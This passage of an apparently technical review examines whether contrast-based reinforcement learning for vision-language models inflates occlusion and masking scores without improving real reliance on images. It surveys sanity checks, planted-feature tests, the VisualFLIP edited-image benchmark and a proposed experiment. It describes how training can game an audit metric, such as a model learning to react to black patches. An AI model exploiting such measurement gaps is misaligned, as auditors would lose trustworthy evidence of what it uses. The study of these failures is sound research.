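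Before applying PGPO, Ye and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether the divergence reflected how much a token depends on the image. Tokens that another model had marked as impossible to infer without the image had higher divergences than other tokens. In image captions, words for objects that were in the image had higher divergences than words for objects the model had made up. Both results support the measure for a model that has not yet been trained on it.

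*PRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, June 2026) objects to all such measures, arguing that a high divergence may reflect "brittle" sensitivity instead of real use of the image. Some tokens change a lot when patches disappear, but they change just as much under noise too faint to alter what the picture shows, so reinforcing them would train the model on noise.

Their remedy is to measure both effects. If S is a token's divergence under heavy masking and S′ its divergence under faint noise, the corrected score is approximately

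S · max(0, 1 − S′/S)

A token with S = 2 keeps a score of 1.8 if S′ = 0.2, but drops to 0.2 if S′ = 1.8. PRPO averaged 54.0% on the 3B model, compared with 52.1% for VPPO and 51.7% for the better version of PAPO.

The correction removes tokens that react to any small disturbance, but it wouldn't detect a model that had learned to react specifically to black patches. Faint noise contains no black patches, so S′ would stay low and the inflated S would go uncorrected. Li and colleagues' correction therefore addresses instability in the model, but not the effects of training on the mask.

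### Rewards for attention and for divergence

*Faithful-MR1* (May 2026) uses the contrast more indirectly. Its training data marks the regions of each image that are relevant to the question. In the first stage, the model learns to direct 80% of a special token's attention to those regions before it starts reasoning. In the second stage, the method masks those regions and finds the tokens in the response whose probabilities change most. A response with a correct answer gets an extra reward if those tokens attend to the image more than twice as much as the others do.

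This gives the model no direct reward for a larger divergence, although it could still learn to move its attention without making better use of the image. With the same 19,200 training examples, the 7B model averaged 51.3%, compared with 49.5% for VPPO and 47.9% for GRPO. The comparison isn't quite even because only *Faithful-MR1* trains on the marked regions.

GMRL (June 2026) again rewards the divergence itself, but with several safeguards. Zhu and colleagues developed it as an exploratory addition to their benchmark, VisualFLIP. They blend noise only into the region of the image that determines the answer. For each question, they rank eight responses by total divergence and adjust their rewards by amounts ranging from −0.10 for the lowest to +0.10 for the highest. A correct response therefore always earns at least 0.90 and a wrong one at most 0.10.

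PAPO adjusts the masked output directly, whereas GMRL's bonus only makes some responses more likely than others, so the model would have to change what it writes to raise the divergence. This and the limit on the bonus make the divergence harder to inflate, but two weaknesses remain.

Zhu and colleagues add up the divergence over all the tokens in a response. No token's divergence can be negative, so longer responses will tend to rank higher. The limit on the bonus also stops working when all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong. Their rewards then differ only in the bonus, so training would reward divergence alone, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation stretches the bonus to about ±1.5.

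Zhu and colleagues warn that, despite their safeguards, a model trained for much longer could still inflate the divergence by using unrelated tokens, which resembles what happened in PAPO's collapse.

They then tested the model on VisualFLIP's pairs of original and edited images. Compared with GRPO alone, GMRL raised the share of pairs with both answers correct from 12.2% to 13.7%. Among pairs with at least one correct answer, the share in which the model gave the same answer to both images fell from 44.1% to 42.6%.

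The improvement was largest for edits to visible properties such as colours and printed values, where repeated answers fell from 50.4% to 45.3%. Results were slightly worse on edits that changed a rule, such as the position of a mirror. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a box around an object doesn't cover the rule. They trained only one model with one random seed, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

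### Three claims about contrast training

People who recommend these methods may be claiming that accuracy rose, that the model relies more on the image, or that the masked divergence still measures that reliance after training. Each claim could be true without the next, and the experiments test some much more thoroughly than others.

| Method | How training uses the masked contrast | Evidence of reliance on the image that doesn't use masks |
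|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Increases it directly | Gains on image-dependent questions, error analysis, attention maps |
| VPPO | Selects tokens and weights responses | Gains on image-dependent questions |
| PGPO | Redistributes credit among tokens | Gains on image-dependent questions |
| *Faithful-MR1* | Finds the tokens whose attention it rewards | Accuracy across ten versions of each image |
| PRPO | Redistributes credit, after a check for noise | Gains on image-dependent questions |
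| GMRL | Rewards responses that rank higher | Answers to edited images |

The evidence for higher accuracy is good, though the headline figures often exaggerate what the contrast adds. For example, the 18.7% average improvement that Ye and colleagues report is a difference in points from the model before any reinforcement learning, while their lead over DAPO is about two points. Most of the experiments use models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the gains carry over to today's much larger models.

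There is some evidence that the models rely more on the image. PAPO's better counting is hard to explain otherwise. Its attention maps also shifted towards salient objects and away from empty areas, although attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. When Wang and colleagues added images of pure noise to text-only questions, PAPO scored about as well as GRPO or slightly better, so it hadn't learned to follow images indiscriminately.

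The tests on altered images are more direct, because a learned reaction to black patches can't inflate their scores. *Faithful-MR1* reports results on DynaMath, a benchmark that counts a question as correct only if the model answers all ten visual versions correctly. With GRPO alone, the 3B model's average over all benchmarks rose from 38.8% to 39.6%, but its DynaMath score fell from 13.6% to 11.6%, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that a model copes better when the image changes. *Faithful-MR1* raised the DynaMath score to 18.6%. The gain could partly reflect better mathematics, but it is stronger evidence of reliance on the image than a larger masked divergence would be.

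None of these experiments tests the third claim. Ye and colleagues come closest, since they tracked the average divergence during training and found that it rose along with accuracy. They interpret this as better visual perception, which is plausible because PGPO doesn't reward a larger divergence directly. But the model always had an image during training, so training didn't constrain its output without one. That output could have drifted and increased the divergence even if the model's use of images had stayed the same. They report no separate measure of reliance on the image from the same stages of training that could distinguish these two explanations.

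These methods probably pose different risks to occlusion checks. PAPO without entropy penalties changes the masked output directly, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence that the model relies on what was masked. VPPO, PGPO and PRPO use the contrast only to direct learning, so there is less reason to expect the score to become unreliable. Even with PAPO, the ranking of patches may stay more reliable than the size of their scores, because its masks are random and a general reaction to black squares would raise every patch's score by a similar amount.

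Testing this would require occlusion attributions for the same model before and after contrast training, and separate evidence of what the model used each time. None of the studies above reports such a comparison. Wang and colleagues had suitable models, because they trained the 3B model with γ at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If the masked divergence still measured reliance, the models with a higher divergence should have responded more accurately to image changes that involved no masks.

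## Tests that could show whether the scores still track what a model uses

An auditor who suspects that training has inflated a model's occlusion scores needs a test that inflated scores would fail. Researchers designed the best-known tests of explanation methods to detect methods that produce much the same heat map whatever the model has learned, which is a different problem.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

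An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using any model, and its output looks a lot like the heat maps from some popular explanation methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputes the heat map at each step. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change a lot. The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. It then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

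Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed the weight test because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

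Researchers still use these checks. Sarpong and Commey's checklist calls for at least one of them whenever someone reports an attribution. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies the weight test to a model that identifies bird species. Randomising only the model's class prototypes, the learned examples it compares images with, cut accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5% and the correlation between old and new explanations from 1 to 0.

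### Criticisms and revisions

A method can fail the weight test because of the task. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a correct map from a trained network should highlight it, and a map from a random network may highlight it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built a task without this problem. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images they had cut. Guided Backprop's maps for this network differed clearly from its maps for a random one. They conclude that the checks give no reason to prefer plain gradients over Guided Backprop, and that the checks may be too easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

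Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the weight test and occlusion-based tests rank methods very differently. Guided Backprop does badly on the weight test but clearly beat three gradient-based methods when they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest. They trace part of the disagreement to noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

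(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009, the factor is then about 0.009, so the maps count as almost completely different. A method that returns random numbers would therefore get an excellent result.

They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it, so a faithful map will give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which copy information past a layer, change even less. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

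The explanation's formula can also cause problems. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that multiplying the gradient by the input carries the input's structure into the map, which makes maps look alike whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

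Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two revisions. One averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more disordered the scores become once every weight is random:

(H after − H before) / H before

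The entropy version of the check uses the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores. In a test of the checks' reliability, where 1 is perfect, the original check scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. All the explanation methods tested changed to some degree when the model's weights changed, so they all passed the basic requirement, which makes a pass weak evidence for any one of them.

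### Why an inflated occlusion score passes

Occlusion passes the weight test almost automatically because it computes every score from the model's outputs. Passing therefore proves little, as the two sentiment classifiers from earlier show. They agree on every real review but not on masked ones, and occlusion ranks word A highest for Model 1 and word B highest for Model 2. If either word is swapped for another and the result is still a real review, the effect on both models is identical, so at most one of these rankings can be right about such swaps. Both sets of scores still pass the test, because once all the weights are randomised, each model will probably give nearly the same output whatever words are visible, and the scores will change completely, falling to around zero.

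*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its heat maps pass both the weight-randomisation test and ROAR. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which uses random masks, the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomised. These results rule out an explanation that ignores the model, but not one that reflects a learned reaction to masks, since randomising the weights destroys that reaction too.

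Inflated scores can even improve a model's result on the weight test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies the test to deletion scores for neural networks that plan delivery routes. The paper changes the input that the explanation ranks highest and counts how often the network's decision changes. Trained networks changed their decisions about 1.7 times as often as random ones for one architecture, and about 3.5 times or more for others. The paper infers that part of the first architecture's score comes from its design rather than from learning. But if training had taught a network to change its decision whenever something was missing, the trained network's count would rise while the random network's would not, which would make the ratio look better.

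The label test might catch one kind of score inflation. Suppose training has taught a model to lose confidence whenever a grey square covers the middle of a picture, whatever is there. A copy trained the same way on shuffled labels would probably learn the same reaction, so the two models' occlusion maps would look alike. But a reaction that depends on the picture's content would differ between the two models, so the test would not flag it.

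### Consistency of the metrics

A metric that gives erratic results can't be measuring faithfulness well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tests metrics for consistency with techniques from psychological testing. It compares how a metric ranks explanation methods on different images, much as one would compare rankings from different examiners. If the metric is reliable, the rankings should be similar for most images.

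They used a small image classifier with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, four explanation methods and an edge detector. Agreement between images is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. These are the results after removing the 100 top-ranked pixels:

| Replacement rule | Alpha with the edge detector included | Alpha without it |
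|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Agreement between images was low throughout, and some of it came from the edge detector ranking worst. The top method on average also depended on the replacement rule. Gradient times input came first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, where a smaller fall is better, the order reversed and the edge detector was among the best.

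For SHAP, the drops in the model's confidence in these two versions of the test had a correlation of 0.77 across images. This counts against the metric, because a large drop is a good result in one version and a bad result in the other. The likely reason is that the model's confidence drops easily on some images whichever pixels change, so the score partly measures how sensitive the model is to any change in the image.

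Tomsett and colleagues tested one model and caution that their results show only what can happen. Consistency is also a weaker property than accuracy. If a model had learned to lose all confidence whenever grey pixels covered the main object, every method that highlights the object would do well on every image. Alpha could then approach 1 even if the model mostly used the background.

Comparing replacement rules is a more promising way to find inflated scores. A model that has learned to react to grey should have much larger occlusion scores with grey than with a filler it has never seen. But ordinary models also respond differently to different fillers, so the auditor would need to know how large the difference was before the model was trained on occlusion signals.

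### Planted features

Randomisation and consistency tests don't include an independent record of what the model uses, but a planted feature can provide one. Suppose someone inserts the made-up word "zork" into half the reviews in a training set and labels all of those positive, regardless of their content. After training, they add "zork" to 1,000 new negative reviews, and the model changes its answer to "positive" on 980 of them. The model relies on the word, so a sound explanation of those answers should rank it at or near the top.

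In a 2022 study with this design, described by Madsen and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues added artificial cues to real text datasets and checked whether importance measures found them. The results varied so much that the researchers concluded faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

Yona and Greenfeld did something similar with images of handwritten digits, adding a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, and each reached 99% accuracy. Because they chose the shape at random, the digit doesn't predict it, so the shape network must be using the shape.

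A harder version used pairs of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Each image contained one photograph from a group of classes including "espresso" and "banana" and another from a group including "baboon" and "payphone", in random positions. The label was always the class from the first group. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, its gradient maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while maps from a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both.

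They judged the maps by eye and did not test occlusion, but their images could be used to test whether occlusion scores are inflated. An auditor could swap the digit for another and leave the shape alone. If the shape network's answer and confidence stay the same, the digit doesn't affect its output, so a high occlusion score for the digit would have to come from the mask.

The main limit of planted-cue tests is that their results may not carry over to natural features. Madsen and colleagues point out that if faithfulness depends on the model and the task, a result from a dataset with planted cues is weak evidence about a model trained on the original data. Planted cues also tend to be small and separate from the rest of the input, so a single mask can cover them. A mask can't cover the texture of an animal's coat or the tone of a review as cleanly. If occlusion misses an obvious planted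 cue, that is a serious warning, but finding one doesn't show that it would find subtler features.

Planting a feature also requires control over the training data. An auditor who receives a finished model has to edit its inputs instead.

### Editing the image so that the answer changes

VisualFLIP, which Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, applies this idea to vision-language models. It contains 687 pairs of images with the same question but different correct answers. For example, a weight in a diagram might change from 8 kg to 4 kg, or a mirror might turn so that a laser beam ends somewhere else.

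A program drew 515 of the pairs from 13 templates and calculated both answers. For the other 172, Zhu and colleagues took existing problems, filtered out questions that seemed answerable from the text, and used an image generator to edit the rest. People checked every pair.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model answers both images correctly. The collapse rate covers only pairs with at least one correct answer:

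collapse rate = pairs with the same answer to both images / pairs with at least one correct answer

Since the correct answers differ, a model that repeats itself must be wrong about one of the images. These are some of the results for the 24 models:

| Model | Pair accuracy (%) | Collapse rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
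| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 38.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 53.0 |

Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5-mini solved a similar share of pairs, but GPT-5-mini repeated its answer far more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that answering correctly and updating an answer are related but distinct abilities.

The collapse rate still depends on accuracy, because a pair with two correct answers can't collapse. The published percentages imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered exactly one image correctly in 269 pairs and repeated that answer for the other image in 176 of them, or 65%. For GLM-4.6V the figures are 138 of 252, or 55%. GLM-4.6V's collapse rate is half as high mainly because it solved many more pairs. It was only somewhat less likely to repeat its answer when it got only one image right. Comparisons of a model before and after training should therefore look at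 the half-right pairs separately. Otherwise, training that only improves a model's mathematics could appear to make it use images more.

A model may also change its answer because it is unstable. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues made edits of similar size to parts of the image that don't affect the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones, which is close to ideal. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the relevant edits and 40% of the irrelevant ones, so many of its changes probably had little to do with the evidence.

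The benchmark includes five models that other developers made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning and giving it tools for operating on images. Their collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%, compared with 53.0% for the original model. Being able to inspect an image more closely evidently didn't make these models much better at changing their answers.

VisualFLIP could expose an inflated occlusion score because it edits images instead of masking them. If contrast training doubled the effect of blacking out an image but left the response to edits unchanged, the larger occlusion score would be weak evidence that the model relies more on images. This is a better test than any of the randomisation checks. But a model may also repeat its answer after an edit because it looked at the right place and misread a small change. Collapse rates fell when Zhu and colleagues changed more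 of the relevant objects, which suggests that this happens. They also relied on visual inspection to rule out traces of editing, and they describe the benchmark as a test of behaviour that can't show how a model reached its answer.

### Black images and regenerated content

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) also use masking. They count the questions that a model answers correctly with the real image but incorrectly with a black one. They followed three families of vision-language models from the base model through supervised training to reinforcement learning. Average benchmark accuracy rose at each stage, but the black-image measure did not rise steadily, which is evidence that higher accuracy needn't mean better vision.

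The measure would be a poor check on a model after contrast training. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-choice questions correctly with the image. If it can only guess when the image is black, it will still get about a quarter of those 70 right, which gives a score of about 52. If training teaches it to avoid the right answer whenever the image is black, the score rises to 70, although the model uses the image no better than before.

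This kind of inflation might be detectable, because accuracy on black images would fall below chance. But accuracy would also fall if the model sensibly declined to answer. Another measure from Li and colleagues could help, which counts the mathematics questions that a model answers correctly both with the real image and with a black image plus a written description of the real one. A model that had learned to fail whenever the image was black would do badly on this measure, so a rise in the first measure together with a fall in this one would be a warning sign.

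*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, from November 2026, replaces content instead of blacking it out. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, audit models that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance video. These models work on numerical features that another network extracts from the video. The audit has four steps:

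1. A network turns the features into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a person under restraint.
2. The audit deletes some nodes from the graph, for example every outcome and the events that led to it.
3. A generator adds noise to the original features and then removes it, guided by the altered graph.
4. The detector, which the audit never changes, scores the new features. The audit compares its performance with its performance on features regenerated from the complete graph.

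On one dataset, regeneration alone barely affected the six detectors, changing their AUC by between −0.10 and 0.30 points. AUC is a standard measure of how well a detector ranks anomalous moments above normal ones. Deleting the outcomes and the events leading to them lowered AUC by between 4.23 and 6.78 points. Deleting the same number of random nodes lowered it by at most 1.13 points, although this changed the features by about as much.

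D'Amicantonio and Bondarev then tested the effect of using the audit's own parts to train for contrast between the altered version and the original. The table gives the average loss over the six detectors.

| Parts trained for contrast | AUC points lost without the outcome chains | AUC points lost without random nodes |
|---|---|---|
| The graph network only | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| The graph network and the generator | 15.2 | 17.7 |
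| Neither | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Training the generator for contrast produced by far the largest drops, but they were meaningless because random deletions did at least as much harm. The detectors stayed the same throughout, so the extra loss came entirely from the audit. This is the clearest demonstration that a contrast reward can create the effect it is supposed to measure, although here the reward changed the generator used in the audit, not the detectors being audited.

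D'Amicantonio and Bondarev recommend the version in the top row. It passes their comparison with random nodes, but it produces a clear effect only with a contrast reward, which used labels marking which training videos contained anomalies. Some of the 5.8-point drop may therefore reflect how the graph network learned to represent outcomes. However, the graph network was trained without the detectors, so differences between detectors are easier to trust than the overall size of the drop.

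Regenerated features contain no black or grey patches, so a detector's learned reaction to such patches would not distort this test as it could the black-image measure. However, some of the deleted content may survive, because the generator starts from a noisy copy of the original features. Regenerating them with no graph at all changed performance by at most 0.15 points. A small drop could therefore mean that the detector ignores the deleted content or that the generator restored it.

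### An experiment that would divide the views

An experiment could combine planted features and edits to test all four views on the same model. It would use an image classifier trained on photographs of objects with several small coloured tags. Each tag's colour would match the object's class at a different rate, such as 60%, 80% or 95%, so that the model learned to rely on some tags more than others. Mismatched tags would be common enough in training that changing a tag would produce an image similar to those the model had been trained on. A test such as MaSF could help confirm this similarity.

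Researchers would train four versions from this checkpoint on the same images for the same number of steps, with several random seeds each. They would train the ordinary version only on whole images. The other three would use random-mask, score-targeted and contrast training, all with grey as the filler.

None of them would train on pairs of edited images. The researchers would then measure how much each version relies on each tag by changing its colour to one associated with another class:

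reliance(i) = f(x) − f(x with tag i changed)

Researchers would compare the model's reliance on the tag, measured by changing the tag's colour, with the tag's occlusion score. They would measure the occlusion score once with a grey filler and once with a filler not used to train any version of the model, such as a patch from another photograph. Reliance and occlusion scores needn't be equal, because a new colour is evidence for a different class, while a mask only removes evidence. But a tag the model relies on more should usually have a higher occlusion score, and if training raises one measure, it should raise the other.

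Suppose contrast training raises the average reliance on a tag from 0.40 to 0.45. With the unseen filler, its occlusion score rises from 0.33 to 0.40, but with grey it rises from 0.35 to 0.75. Most of the increase under grey would then be a reaction to grey patches. The four views predict different results:

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Masking checks are unreliable before any special training | Even in the ordinary version, occlusion scores match reliance poorly and change a lot with the filler. The other versions are not much worse. |
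| Random-mask training makes the checks more reliable | Scores match reliance best in the random-mask version, and the choice of filler matters less there. |
| Training for faithfulness scores improves explanations | Scores match reliance better in the score-targeted version than in the ordinary one, with both fillers. |
| Optimising a masking score destroys its meaning | In the score-targeted and contrast versions, scores under grey rise much more than reliance does. |

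People who favour contrast training would expect the model to rely more on the whole image as the score rises. Testing this would require swapping the objects as well as the tags, since the tags are only part of the image.

The edits are needed as well as the unseen filler, because a model might learn to lose confidence whenever anything seems to be missing. Its scores would then rise with both fillers, and only the edits would show that its reliance hadn't changed. The experiment should also include two tags whose colours always match, to test whether random-mask training hides the model's reliance on them, as in the example of the postcode and the town. If so, this would count against using single-feature scores after random-mask training, even if they worked well for all the other tags.

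Contrast training might inflate the scores under grey but leave the ranking of the tags intact. Training several contrast versions with different reward weights would show how strong the reward can be before the ranking also becomes unreliable.

Coloured tags are much simpler than the evidence in most real images, so a second round could use VisualFLIP's templates. The program that draws each scene has the position of every object and can recalculate the answer after any change. Researchers could mask an object in one copy, edit it in another and compare the effects on answers to questions that require counting or following a path.
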